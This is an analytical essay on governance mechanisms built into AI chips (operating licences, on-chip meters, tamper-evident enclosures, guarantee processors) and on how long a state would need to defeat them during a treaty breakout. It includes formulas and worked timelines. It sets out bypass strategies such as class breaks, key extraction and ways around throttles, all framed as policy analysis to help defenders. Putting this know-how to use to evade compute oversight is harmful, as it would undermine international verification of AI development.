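# How long a state would need to defeat governance mechanisms built into AI chips, and what that adds to breakout time

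## What the mechanisms are and what breakout time measures

Companies train the most capable AI systems on AI chips, which are processors specialised for training or running AI models. A large training run uses thousands of these chips, and very few firms can design or make them. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) traces the supply chain to Nvidia for chip design, TSMC for fabrication, and ASML and a few others for the manufacturing equipment. Large quantities of chips are also harder to move across borders than data and algorithms, which can be emailed. Proposals for international limits on AI therefore tend to focus on controlling chips.

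Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, offer a worked-out draft. A coalition led by the United States and China would forbid any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP (floating-point operations, the elementary arithmetic steps of a computation) and would approve and monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. The upper line is low by the standards of recent models: they put DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, at about 4 × 10²⁴. It also takes fewer chips to cross than one might guess. The H100, the Nvidia data-centre chip that much of this literature takes as its example, manages something like 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second in real training, so about 1,000 of them would reach the line in a month. (A capability worth breaking a treaty for may well need far more than that.)

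The draft would let people continue using existing AI systems, and the chips that run those systems can also train new ones. Each state would keep a large stock of chips, and the other parties would want some assurance about how those chips are used. One way to get it is a hardware governance mechanism, which is a feature of a chip, its firmware or its housing that reports or limits how the chip is used, so that others can check or enforce a rule. A governed chip is an AI chip with a working mechanism of this kind. A legacy chip left the factory before anyone required such mechanisms and has none.

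### Breakout

A breakout is a party's move from compliance to a capability that the agreement forbids. The idea comes from nuclear non-proliferation. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) explain in *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* that nuclear breakout time is how long a state would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one weapon, and that it can determine how often inspectors visit. They doubt that anyone can calculate breakout time as reliably for AI, because the relation between training compute and what a model can do is poorly understood, whereas uranium stocks and enrichment plants yield a usable estimate. That objection applies mostly to the last stage of a breakout, the training itself. How long a state needs to free its chips from their restrictions is closer to an ordinary engineering question, although a hard one.

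Breakout time can be measured from two starting points. Total breakout time runs from the decision to break out until the forbidden capability exists. Overt breakout time starts later, at the first act other parties can detect. Suppose a state needs fourteen months in all and spends the first ten on laboratory work that nobody notices. Its total breakout time is fourteen months, but its overt breakout time, during which other parties can respond, is four months.

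Not all of those four months are usable, because governments take time to act. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, includes this delay in a model of a pause between two AI powers. His response window is the time the lagging country would need to catch up with the frozen frontier, minus the delay before the other country's response takes effect. In his example, the lagging country starts six months behind and would need 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause. After two years it would need only 5.74 months, because its computing power has kept growing while the frontier stood still. The inputs are illustrative, not estimates for any real country. In this example, if getting past the mechanisms added three visible months, that would lengthen the catch-up time by a quarter at the start of the pause and by about half after two years.

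### Firmware, keys and attestation

Firmware is the low-level software that starts a chip and controls basic functions such as clock speed, power and memory. Anyone who can replace the firmware can usually switch off a rule that the firmware enforces, so chip makers protect it with cryptography. The maker generates two mathematically linked numbers, a private key that it keeps secret and a public key that anyone may know. It signs the firmware with the private key, and the chip uses the public key to check that the signature is genuine and that nobody has changed the code since it was signed. In secure boot, the chip runs this check when it powers up and loads only firmware with a valid signature.

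In remote attestation, the chip uses its own private key to sign a statement of its identity and state, including which firmware it is running. A distant party with the matching public key can verify the statement without visiting the site. This works only if the private key stays secret inside the chip, because a government that copied it could sign false reports on any computer.

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an isolated part of a processor that keeps its code and data inaccessible to the rest of the machine, including the operating system. Together with attestation, it lets an outsider learn which program ran on someone else's computer without seeing the data that program processed.

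Most of these parts already exist on AI chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes how, on the H100, Nvidia fuses keys into the chip at manufacture, secure boot verifies the firmware, and a TEE in the accompanying central processor verifies the attestation reports. But Nvidia built these features for cloud computing, where several customers share the same machines. A study by the think tank RAND, which Ansari quotes, found that they do not protect the chip's own operation from physical attack. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024) notes that users of current TEEs have to trust both the physical implementation and the manufacturer's honesty. Rival states have little of either kind of trust, since one side's companies may well have designed the chip that the other side holds.

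### Four mechanisms

An operating licence is a signed digital permission without which a chip stops or slows down. It covers a limited period or amount of work, after which the chip needs a new one. In the RAND design that Ansari describes, a chip without a valid licence drops to 1% of its performance. Withholding a licence restricts use, but the licence alone gives the other parties no information about what the chip did while the licence was valid.

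A usage limit restricts what a chip may do even with a valid licence. It might cap the total number of operations, or the number of other chips it can exchange data with at high speed. A cap on operations needs a meter on the chip to count them. The count can also go into a signed report, so this mechanism can both prevent use above the cap and report how much the chip has been used.

Location verification reports where a chip is. A server at a known place sends the chip a challenge, the chip signs a reply, and the round-trip time puts an upper bound on the distance between them, because no signal travels faster than light. The check prevents nothing by itself, but a licensing authority could refuse to renew the license of a chip that fails it.

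A tamper-evident enclosure is a housing around a chip, a server or a whole rack that nobody can open and close again without leaving a trace. It shows only whether somebody has been inside, and usually an inspector has to examine it to find out. Its main use is to protect the other three mechanisms, any of which may fail once the owner has physical access to the silicon.

Writers on hardware security use several similar words for such protection. O'Gara and colleagues define them as follows, with "anti-tamper" as the general term for anything that makes physical tampering harder:

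- *Tamper-proof*: tampering is impossible within the capabilities and budget of any relevant attacker.
- *Tamper-resistant*: tampering costs more than some relevant attackers can afford, but not all of them.
- *Tamper-evident*: the design does not prevent tampering, but an inspector can notice it quickly and cheaply.
- *Tamper-responding* (their word is "tamper-respondent"): the hardware reacts when it senses tampering, for example by deleting its keys when somebody opens the enclosure.

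Whether an enclosure is tamper-proof or only tamper-resistant depends as much on the attacker's budget as on the hardware. An enclosure that is tamper-proof against smugglers may be only tamper-resistant against a major state. The usefulness of tamper evidence depends on whether the attacker minds being found out.

### An attacker that owns the chips

*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) sorts the contexts in which these mechanisms might be used into three types, by how much attackers will spend and how much they fear discovery. Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers wrote it for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, and O'Gara and colleagues reproduce its definitions. In a minimally adversarial context, attackers spend little and are very averse to discovery. In a covertly adversarial context, they will spend substantial resources but still want to avoid being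 caught. In an openly adversarial context, they will spend very heavily and do not care whether they are discovered.

A signatory considering cheating normally starts in the covert context, where it tries to stay hidden. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, assumes that members of an agreement want to stay hidden even in the worst case. It borrows a model from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell in which, to deter cheating, the probability of detection multiplied by the loss from being caught must exceed the gain from cheating. On this view, a verification system does not have to make every forbidden computation physically impossible.

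That seems right for a state that means to stay in the agreement. It is less convincing for a state in breakout, because being caught does the state less harm as it nears the forbidden capability. Much of the harm comes from how the other parties respond (ending their own restraint, imposing sanctions, perhaps disrupting the project by force), and all of these responses take time. A state two years short of the capability has a great deal to lose from discovery, but a state two months short may expect to reach it before the responses take effect. Secrecy then matters little, and the state can move to the open context and have its technicians cut through the enclosures in full view. A war, or the collapse of the agreement for some unrelated reason, could have the same effect much earlier.

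The mechanisms therefore have to cope with both kinds of attacker, possibly in the same year. While the state is still hiding, a seal and a visiting inspector may be enough to deter it. CNAS says tamper evidence may be enough where occasional physical inspections are possible, and Ansari argues that it is the right standard for governance hardware, on the model of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Tamper evidence helps with detection, so a broken seal can start the overt clock, but once the state has stopped hiding, any further delay has to come from the work of freeing the chips.

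Chip security has historically protected users from outsiders, as O'Gara and colleagues point out, but with governance mechanisms the user may be the attacker. A thief with a stolen phone or payment terminal typically has little time and only one device, and if he breaks it he has nothing left to attack. A state owns its chips, so it can study them in its own laboratories for as long as it likes, repeat failed experiments and destroy samples to learn how the rest work. Using up 100 chips from a stock of 100,000 would reduce the state's capacity by 0.1%. Having spare chips weakens tamper response in particular, because erasing a sample chip's keys only hurts an attacker who needed that chip.

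This freedom has some limits. If inspectors count chips, the state would have to pass off the missing samples as ordinary hardware failures or set them aside before the count began. A breakout also needs many working chips, whereas a thief may need only one success, so it matters a great deal whether what the state learns from the samples makes the rest easy to unlock.

### How ready the mechanisms are

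Nobody has yet deployed a version of these mechanisms designed to withstand a state's attempts to defeat it. Ansari reviewed the published proposals in April 2026, sorted them into 20 mechanisms and rated each one's readiness on a four-point scale. "Currently deployable" means production systems or functional prototypes exist. "Near-term" means the mechanism still needs engineering work but no fundamental research. "Requires R&D" covers plausible ideas without a working prototype, and "speculative" covers concepts with no clear path to implementation.

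| Mechanism | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|
| Operating licence enforced by the chip | Requires R&D |
| Usage limit based on on-chip metering | Requires R&D |
| Location verification | Near-term for software methods; requires R&D for versions with strong tamper resistance |
| Remote attestation | Near-term on commercial TEEs; requires R&D for resistance to a state with physical access |
| Separate monitoring processor in a tamper-proof enclosure | Requires R&D |
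| Physical inspection of data centres | Currently deployable |

Ansari's main finding is that the mechanisms a multilateral treaty needs most are also the least mature. This is especially true of mechanisms inside the chip. Of the six mechanisms he considers central to treaty verification, four require R&D: on-chip metering, hardware off-switches, the enclosed monitoring processor, and cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model. The other two are physical inspection and control of the chip supply chain, which governments can largely begin with existing methods.

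The ratings are Ansari's own reading of the open literature, without a formal survey of experts. Ansari allows that chip makers or intelligence agencies may have made more progress in private. The ratings measure whether engineers can build a mechanism, not how long it would last under attack. Software-based location checks could be ready early, but a state with a laboratory could still defeat them quickly.

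In January 2024, CNAS expected the main technical challenge to be adequate hardware security, especially tamper evidence and tamper-proofing, and estimated that leading firms could achieve it with 18 months to four years of involved effort. In the meantime, it suggested starting with firmware updates that include an early form of operating licence, then moving to tamper-evident devices, and then to devices that are progressively harder to tamper with. Ansari adds another four years, also from the CNAS report, for the new chips to become sufficiently widespread, which makes a total of five and a half to eight years from the start of serious work. It is doubtful that this work has begun in earnest, because when Ansari wrote, more than two years after the CNAS estimate, nobody had fabricated either of the two leading designs for on-chip metering or tested them against physical attack.

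*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, is somewhat more hopeful. It concludes that states could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. One scheme it describes would install narrow-purpose verification hardware in the data centres and add a jointly verified facility for confidential computations, so it may depend less on redesigning the AI chips. That could matter a good deal for timing, because every chip made before the redesigned ones arrive adds to the stock of legacy chips.

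## How bypass time adds to breakout time

A state that wants to break out using governed chips has to find a way past the mechanism, apply it to enough chips, and then run the forbidden training. Four quantities describe how long this takes and how much of it other parties can see:

- *D* is the bypass development time, which the state spends finding and perfecting a way past the mechanism on sample chips.
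- *H* is the covert head start, meaning the part of that development the state completes before other parties detect anything.
- *R* is the rollout time, which the state spends applying the finished bypass to enough chips for the forbidden run.
- *T* is the time the forbidden training run takes on those chips.

Total breakout time is D + R + T. Overt breakout time leaves out the development work done in secret:

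overt breakout time = max(0, D − H) + R + T

The term max(0, D − H) is the development work left when other parties notice. It is zero if the state has finished by then.

Without any mechanism, a state that broke out openly would need only T. The mechanism therefore adds max(0, D − H) + R to overt breakout time, or only R if the state finishes development in secret. Suppose a state needs four years to develop a way to defeat a mechanism and does all of that work undetected in a laboratory. If it can then unlock its chips in two weeks, the other parties have two extra weeks to respond. The four years of development postpone the earliest possible breakout and give intelligence agencies longer to find the laboratory, but they don't lengthen the response window.

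The time to develop a bypass should be a separate term because most of the development work is done once per chip design, however many chips the state later unlocks. *The Role of Cost in the Integration of Security Features* (2021), which covers smart card chips, notes that designing a hardware attack takes a long time and requires testing many methods, and that an attack may cost only a fraction of what the chip cost to develop.

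The formula simplifies both D and H. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, point out that a state under verification may help to design or manufacture the mechanism, which gives it a chance to plant a subtle flaw. That state could have most of its head start before the agreement enters into force. They also expect a covert effort to involve perhaps hundreds of specialists, whereas a state in open breach might deploy thousands. Work that would take another six months at the covert pace could then take much less time, although adding people rarely speeds up research in proportion.

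The formula also applies only to mechanisms that stop a chip from working. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) distinguish agreements that only verify what chips do from agreements in which the chips enforce the rules. Under verification alone, each party keeps a large amount of unrestricted computing power, which it could redirect to forbidden work as soon as it abandoned the agreement. It would have nothing to bypass, so overt breakout time would be T.

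### Class breaks and per-chip bypasses

How long rollout takes depends mostly on whether the state can copy the bypass or has to repeat it on each chip. A class break is a bypass that unlocks every chip of a design with little extra work per chip. A firmware flaw or a stolen key that lets the state issue its own operating licences might allow one. R is then roughly the time needed to install an update across the data centres, and it hardly depends on the number of chips.

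A per-chip bypass needs separate physical work on each chip. Petrie and Aarne list what limits such an attack at scale: the success rate of the modifications, the supply of equipment, and the time and cost of each modification. Apart from cost, these fit into a simple formula:

R = n/(y·r)

Here n is the number of working chips the state needs, r is the number it can process per day, and y is the share that survive. The state has to process n/y chips to end up with n, so a low y slows the rollout and uses up more of the stock. At 80% survival, a state with 90,000 governed chips could never get 80,000 working ones.

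Some per-chip attacks become class breaks. If every chip of a design holds the same secret key, a laboratory may need months of delicate work to extract the key from one chip, but that key then unlocks all the others.

Aarne and Petrie think this difference matters to whether an agreement would hold at all. In the best case, they write, defection from a rule-enforcing agreement would be gradual and limited in scale because it would require labour-intensive tampering. But they find it hard to rule out a software or firmware flaw that would let a state compromise large numbers of devices very quickly. Its rivals' chips would still obey the rules, and if changing the rules required every party's signature, the state could keep its rivals bound by refusing to sign.

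In their simple model of two rival powers, a state gains by defecting first if V × (1 − p) × w is greater than 1, where V is the value it places on winning an AI race relative to staying in the agreement, p is the probability that the race ends in catastrophe, and w is the first defector's chance of winning if there is no catastrophe. With V at 1.5 and p at 10%, defection pays only if w is above 74%. A fast class break would raise w, and slow work on each chip would keep it lower, but the model does not link w to a number of months.

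### A worked timeline

The inputs in this example are illustrative, not estimates for any real chip or country. Suppose development takes 12 months, the training run takes 3 months, and the state needs 80,000 working chips.

With a class break that takes half a month to install, overt breakout takes 0 + 0.5 + 3 = 3.5 months if the state completed all of its development in secret, and 12 + 0.5 + 3 = 15.5 months if it completed none in secret.

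Suppose the state has to bypass each chip individually, has 200 workstations that each process 3 chips a day, and 80% of the chips survive. It gets 200 × 3 × 0.8 = 480 working chips a day, so it needs about 167 days, or 5.5 months, to get 80,000. In that time it processes 100,000 chips and ruins 20,000 of them.

| Overt breakout time | All development secret (H = 12) | Half secret (H = 6) | None secret (H = 0) |
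|---|---|---|---|
| Class break (R = 0.5) | 3.5 months | 9.5 months | 15.5 months |
| Per-chip bypass (R = 5.5) | 8.5 months | 14.5 months | 20.5 months |

In the table, secrecy makes a difference of 12 months and the type of bypass makes a difference of 5 months. But for a state that has stayed hidden throughout, the type of bypass is the only factor in the table that still matters.

The rollout time falls to 83 days with 400 workstations and to 33 days with 1,000. A state that expects to finish developing the bypass in secret could buy equipment and train technicians during development, if it can do so without attracting attention. So a per-chip bypass is slow to roll out only when it requires something that is hard to get more of, such as a rare instrument or a skill that few people have.

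Counting the whole rollout as visible also favors the defenders. If the state could unlock 16,000 of its 80,000 chips before anyone noticed, the visible part of the rollout would shrink by a fifth, to 133 days. Both R and H therefore depend on what reveals a break and at what scale.

### How many chips the state needs

Real training runs have used very different numbers of chips. Petrie and Aarne describe two from 2024. Meta trained the largest Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s, and the Chinese company DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 in 56 days on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips. O'Gara and colleagues put frontier training at more than 100,000 H100s. The table below applies the example's rate of 480 working chips a day to each of these chip counts.

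| Forbidden run | Chips | Rollout time |
|---|---|---|
| Crossing the 10²⁴ FLOP line of the draft treaty in a month | about 1,000 H100s | 2 days |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2,048 H800s | 4 days |
| Largest Llama 3 model | 16,000 H100s | 33 days |
| Worked example | 80,000 chips | 167 days |
| Frontier run as O'Gara and colleagues describe it | more than 100,000 H100s | more than 208 days |

Even slow physical work adds very little delay if the forbidden capability needs only a few thousand chips. The chip design in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) has the security goal of preventing unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more. That is a sensible scale for frontier training, but 1,000 chips would be enough to cross the draft treaty's threshold in a month.

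The number of chips needed, n, is likely to fall as training methods improve. *Verification for International AI Governance* plans for two unwelcome possibilities: that developers can train large models across several distant data centres with little loss of efficiency, and that better algorithms rapidly increase what a given amount of computing can achieve. Better algorithms would reduce n, T or both. Distributed training would not reduce n, but it would let a state use unlocked chips without first gathering them in one place. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) notes that a shrinking compute requirement does not by itself weaken a regime that monitors every chip, although it increases the number of actors able to breach the agreement. That seems right for detection, but a smaller n would still shorten the rollout delay, R, which halves when the number of chips halves.

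T varies even more, depending on what counts as the forbidden capability. *AI Breakout Time*, an essay posted on LessWrong in September 2026, argues that a pause should keep every actor at least two to three years away from dangerous AI. Progress is hard to predict, and this target is meant to leave at least one year even if the estimate is badly wrong. The essay proposes controlling the distance mainly by limiting which models are permitted and how many chips anyone may hold, so a tighter cap on chips could make up for a more capable permitted model. Its breakout time includes the research needed to reach the capability, whereas the 3 months in the worked example cover only a single run with a known recipe.

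If T were 24 months, a class break with R of half a month would add about 2% to it, and the per-chip rollout of 5.5 months would add about 23%. If T is only 3 months and the parties want a year of warning, the mechanism has to add the other 9 months. If the state has already finished its development in secret, rollout has to take all 9 months, which means limiting the state to about 290 working chips a day instead of 480.

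### Training before every chip is unlocked

The formula adds R and T, which assumes that the state unlocks its last chip before it starts training, but the state doesn't need to wait that long. The simplest alternative is to start with fewer chips and train for longer. In the example, the state finishes soonest this way if it unlocks about 59,000 chips in about 123 days and then trains on them for about another 123. That takes 247 days, about 11 fewer than the 258 days of the full sequence (167 of rollout and 91 of training).

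The state saves far more time if it can add chips to the run as they become available. On average, half of the final number of chips are at work during the rollout, so the rollout adds only half its length to the total. The two stages together take T + R/2 as long as R is no more than twice T. If R is longer than that, training finishes after √(2RT), before the state has unlocked all n chips. In the example, the combined time is 91 + 83, or about 175 days, which is a little under six months instead of eight and a half.

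This is a best case for the attacker, since it assumes that new chips join the run immediately and with no loss of efficiency. In practice, engineers would probably add them in batches and redivide the work each time. But large runs already stop and restart often. Meta counted 466 interruptions in 54 days of its Llama 3 run, mostly from hardware faults, so pausing every week or two to add a batch would not be an unusual burden. The true figure for a competent state is probably between 175 and 258 days, and a cautious defender would plan for the lower end.

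### The fastest route sets the limit

A state may have several routes to the chips it needs, each with its own D, H, R and T, and its overt breakout time is that of the fastest route. If it holds 80,000 legacy chips of comparable performance and can redirect them immediately, overt breakout takes 3 months, whatever protects the governed chips. A hidden supply of newly made chips without governance mechanisms would have the same effect.

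Which route is fastest depends on how long the state can stay hidden. Suppose it can use either the per-chip bypass from the example, with 12 months of development and 5.5 months of rollout, or a class break that takes 24 months to develop and half a month to install. If other parties discover both projects after 12 months, the per-chip bypass is ready and breakout takes another 8.5 months, compared with 15.5 months for the class break. Once the work has gone undetected for 19 months, the class break is at least as fast, and after 24 months it needs only 3.5 months. A patient state with good secrecy will therefore tend to prefer the route with the shortest rollout, almost regardless of how long it takes to develop. Against such a state, defenders who judge a mechanism by D alone would rank these two bypasses in the wrong order.

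The state can also pay several teams to attempt different class breaks and use whichever succeeds first, so a forecast based on the length of a typical attempt would overestimate the bypass time.

A state can also combine routes. Suppose the state in the example has 20,000 legacy chips and unlocks the remaining 60,000 at the usual rate. It can start training on the legacy chips on the first day and add the others as they are unlocked. Under the same best-case assumptions, it finishes in about 138 days instead of 175. The legacy chips are a quarter of the total and cut the time by about a fifth, even though they would be far too few for a quick run by themselves.

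### What defenders can change

The most direct way to prevent one success from unlocking every chip is to give each chip its own secret key, so that a state that extracts one has to repeat the work on the next. Petrie's main design instead stores only a public key on the chip, so there is no secret on it to extract. But anyone who stole the licensing authority's private key could license every chip without touching the hardware. Petrie therefore proposes requiring several independent parties to cooperate to use the private key, and using different keys for different batches of chips.

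Unique keys don't help if the chips share some other secret. Petrie and Aarne consider an enclosure that, when breached, destroys the key to firmware the chip needs to run. They warn that this may not stop a sophisticated state, because obtaining the firmware once would let it unlock all its devices, and a single rogue employee of the manufacturer could leak the firmware. Unique keys also don't protect against a flaw in code or circuitry that every chip has in common.

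Defenders can also make each chip more work to bypass. Petrie proposes scattering thousands of small security blocks across the chip. Each block independently checks for a valid licence and, without one, switches off a small but essential piece of circuitry. A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would take up about 0.5% of an H100. To use the chip, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuitry they control. To illustrate with invented figures, if disabling one block took a minute, disabling 5,000 would occupy a workstation for three and a half days per chip. If 80% of chips survived the process, 200 workstations would take almost five years to produce 80,000 working chips.

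The survival rate would probably be much lower than 80%. If each of those 5,000 edits succeeded 99.9% of the time and any failure ruined the chip, fewer than one chip in a hundred would survive, and the state would have to process about 12 million chips to get its 80,000. It might, however, find ways to work around a few damaged blocks. These calculations are for a design that has not been built. Ansari also considers it a weakness that the blocks lie exposed across the chip's surface with no single tamper-proof boundary around them. The main alternative, one monitoring processor in an enclosure, is easier to protect physically but creates a single point of failure.

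Petrie and Aarne expect large enclosures to be quicker to design and deploy than chip-sized ones, but an attacker who defeats one gets every chip inside. An enclosure around a rack the size of a current Nvidia system would hold 72 chips. If each of the 200 workstations needed a full day per rack and succeeded 80% of the time, the state would have its 80,000 chips in a week.

### Varied designs

Ten thousand identical blocks give little protection against a flaw in their shared design, because a trick that works remotely on one will work on all of them. Petrie proposes putting several kinds of block in each chip. Some would use different cryptographic algorithms, some would do without the random-number generator, and some would use no cryptography. If a third of the blocks belonged to each of three designs, a class break of one design would leave two thirds of the blocks working, and the state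 would have to find another flaw or remove blocks by hand. Diversity lengthens rollout by making it less likely that any single discovery eliminates the per-chip work.

Dividing the stock among different designs, with one design per chip, is a weaker measure and can even make the state's task easier. Suppose a state needs 80,000 chips for a forbidden run and owns 400,000 governed chips, divided evenly among four designs. It can attack the weakest design, and one class break gives it 100,000 chips. If it owns only 100,000 chips, 25,000 of each design, it has to defeat all four designs. Dividing the stock therefore works only when the state needs most of its chips for the run. Batch-specific licensing keys have the same limitation.

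Aarne and Petrie suggest that rival blocs could each supply part of the protection. Every device could carry two monitoring processors, one from each bloc, that lock it if their outputs disagree, inside nested enclosures built by different blocs. Alternatively, each bloc could build the enclosures for the other's chips, which would give it a strong incentive to make them hard to defeat. This would also address planted flaws, which let a state start with its bypass almost developed, because a flaw in one bloc's component would not disable the other's. They think the extra expense would be tolerable if it raised the overhead from about 5% of a chip's cost to 10%.

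### Product generations and samples

Replacing chips quickly can make a head start obsolete, because a bypass for one generation may not work on the next if the new design changes the part that failed. But Petrie and Aarne cite an analysis by Epoch AI, a research institute, which suggests that an old generation stays useful for frontier AI development for 2.7 to 3.9 years after a new one is launched. A state that completed a bypass of the old chips a year after that launch would still have roughly two to three years to use it.

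That estimate also relies on the total stock of computing power continuing to grow fast. Petrie and Aarne note that displacement would take longer if growth slowed, and an agreement that limited AI might well slow it. If a treaty stopped chip production altogether, the attackers would be working on the same designs year after year. Chips wear out, and If Anyone Builds It's *AI Chip Production Monitoring*, a commentary on a draft treaty, puts their life cycle at typically only a few years. But replacing worn-out chips with identical ones would not undo the attackers' progress. Firmware updates can close some holes much sooner, but they only help before a state openly breaches the agreement, because after that it will refuse to install them.

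Limiting access to samples is harder when the attacker already owns the chips. Aarne and Petrie would require owners to send failed devices to a trusted facility for destruction, which would make it hard to pass off laboratory samples as ordinary breakages. The devices would also log when they were switched off, and owners would have to explain any gaps to inspectors. A determined state could probably still obtain the few dozen or few hundred chips it needed, so these rules would add little to D. They are more likely to reduce H, because any missing chip or unexplained gap could lead inspectors to discover the project early. In the worked example, each month of development the state has to do in the open adds a month to overt breakout time.

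Defenders also have a reason not to keep samples too scarce. Aarne and Petrie want independent security researchers to receive randomly selected devices and test attacks on them, because designers can still correct a flaw that the researchers find first. Withholding samples from everyone would slow those researchers more than it would slow a state that already has a large stock of chips.

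## Operating licences and usage limits on the chip

Whether a state can copy a bypass from one chip to the next depends on what each chip checks before it will work. In the off-switch that Petrie proposed in September 2025, a licence goes through six steps:

1. The chip generates a fresh random number, called a nonce.
2. The owner sends the nonce to the authoriser, the body that decides who may use the chip.
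3. If the authoriser approves, it signs a licence for that nonce with its private key and sends the licence back.
4. The chip checks the signature with the matching public key and checks that the licence is for the nonce it issued.
5. If the licence is valid, the chip adds a set amount to its usage allowance.
6. Every authorised operation takes one unit off the allowance. At zero, the chip stops.

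The allowance also starts at zero whenever the chip powers up. The authoriser can therefore stop a chip from working by no longer signing licences, without having to send an "off" command, which could not reliably reach a shielded chip in an unknown building.

The nonce prevents the owner from using a licence twice. If a million chips each carried 10,000 separate licence checks and renewed all of them twice a day for five years, the authoriser would sign about 36 trillion licences. Because a nonce is 128 bits long, the chance that a new nonce would match any of the earlier ones is still only about 1 in 10²⁵.

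Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, describes a simpler version with numbered licences. Each licence names one chip, grants it a number of clock cycles and carries a serial number, and the chip accepts only serial numbers higher than any it has already used. The authoriser can issue these licences in advance, so an owner can stockpile them for use after the authoriser stops signing. Petrie suggests that the authoriser require signed evidence that a chip has used its old licences before issuing more. The chip also needs permanent memory to record which licences it has used, and existing chips may have only tens or hundreds of spare bits. If each licence used up one bit, 100 bits would allow one licence every 18 days over five years.

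### Time left on a licence

A state that leaves the agreement just after a renewal can keep using its chips until the licence's allowance runs out, without having to bypass the mechanism. Petrie (2024) gives the example of a licence for 10¹⁵ clock cycles, which would last an H100 about a week. His later paper also suggests licences that last for days, so that owners have time to fix a lost connection.

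If licences last a month and the forbidden run takes three, the state can complete a third of the run before its chips would stop. A class break that takes half a month to install, with only brief interruptions to the work, would be ready before the licences expire, so the mechanism would add almost no delay. With daily licences, installing the same class break would delay the run by nearly half a month.

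Even short licences do little to prevent small training runs. A stock of 80,000 H100s could perform 10²⁴ FLOP, the draft treaty's limit for a training run, in about nine hours. Preventing such a run requires limiting what the chips can do while their licences are valid.

### Meters and throttles

To enforce an allowance, a chip needs a meter that counts its use and a throttle that stops or slows the chip when the allowance runs out. An attacker who defeats either one can keep using the chip without a licence.

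Petrie's 2024 design counts a chip's clock cycles and compares the count with a usage allowance. Every AI chip can already count clock cycles, and the count corresponds closely to time in use. An attacker might interfere with the signal being counted, or find a way to run the chip without the comparison taking place. To counter the first attack, Petrie would have the chip take several readings and discard the remaining allowance if they disagree. To counter the second, he would tie the comparison to operations that the chip has to perform frequently.

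The H100 already has counters for floating-point operations, memory accesses and power, and designers could add logic to enforce a limit set by a licence. Ansari considers this the cheapest way to build a meter and the weakest against an attacker, because firmware can access the counters, which Nvidia designed for debugging.

Counting clock cycles on a chip shows how long it ran, but not whether it spent a month on one large model or on thousands of small tasks. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposes limiting the computation in a whole training run by placing a secure processor beside each AI chip. Whenever the chip passes an intermediate result to another chip, its processor attaches a signed record of how much computation went into that result. The receiving processor adds its own chip's work to the total. If combining several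 results would take the total over the limit, the processor blocks the operation.

These records must go back to the random numbers from which training started. Otherwise a state could train a model up to the limit, strip the record from the half-trained model and present it as a new one.

The throttle in RAND's licensing design cuts a chip to 1% of its performance, which RAND compares to Intel On Demand, a commercial product that unlocks processor features for paying customers. For a treaty, 1% may be too generous, and a complete stop is safer. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, want mechanisms that make a forbidden run take more than 100 times as long. Slowing every chip to 1% only just reaches that figure, and 100,000 chips at 1% still have the raw computing power of 1,000 at full speed, roughly enough to reach 10²⁴ FLOP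 in a month.

At any setting, the throttle has to control circuits that every useful workload needs. Otherwise, an attacker may be able to get around the allowance by rewriting the training software to use only parts of the chip that the throttle doesn't control. Petrie proposes auditing the chip's layout to confirm that every computing and data path passes through several licence checks.

### Firmware licences on existing chips

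A firmware update is the fastest way to introduce licences. In 2024 Petrie estimated that engineers could produce a proof of concept in about three months and a more robust version in six. In the best case, the update could be on both new chips and chips already sold within a year.

The chips need secure boot, a small amount of memory that the owner can't easily rewrite, and rollback protection, which keeps the owner from reinstalling firmware older than a stored minimum version. Nvidia's public documentation suggests that the H100 has all three. The owner must first cooperate by installing the update and raising the minimum version, and the chip can then attest to both. A state that joined an agreement in good faith could convert some of its legacy chips into governed chips this way.

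*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) also proposes licensing through firmware, and concedes that firmware measures "are not intended to achieve perfect security".

### A guarantee processor in an enclosure

FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantees) moves the rules onto a separate guarantee processor, which the 2024 report calls the "secure processor". The guarantee processor shares a secure enclosure with the AI chip, and in the stronger versions everything entering or leaving the chip must pass through that processor. An interlock keeps the AI chip from executing any instruction the guarantee processor has not approved. Outsiders can then check one small, open-source processor and need to trust much less of the AI chip, whose design is a trade secret.

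The guarantee processor can also check some of the AI chip's work by repeating it. Petrie and Aarne would like it to be able to repeat the work of one of the 192 main processing units on an Nvidia Blackwell chip, which would take about 1/192 of that chip's computing power.

Because the processor is programmable, the parties can change its rules later. Petrie and colleagues propose that it accept new firmware only if a quorum (a minimum number of the authorised parties) has signed it. The processor could also block the AI chip unless the owner installs an update regularly, for example every three months. In a breakout, a state could complete a three-month run between two updates, so the protection would have to come from the limits already programmed into the processor, which stay in force during that time.

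Petrie and Aarne estimate that AI chips with FlexHEG built in would displace older chips in frontier development 3.7 to 7.9 years after serious work starts. Scher and Thiergart estimate that a version added to existing chips would take one to two years to develop and another year to mass-produce and install. By August 2024, designers were building a prototype from off-the-shelf parts for less than $5,000 per unit, but they did not intend it to meet the full security requirements. Ansari says nobody has published an estimate of how much performance the AI chip would lose if all its data had to pass through the guarantee processor.

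### Embedded off-switches

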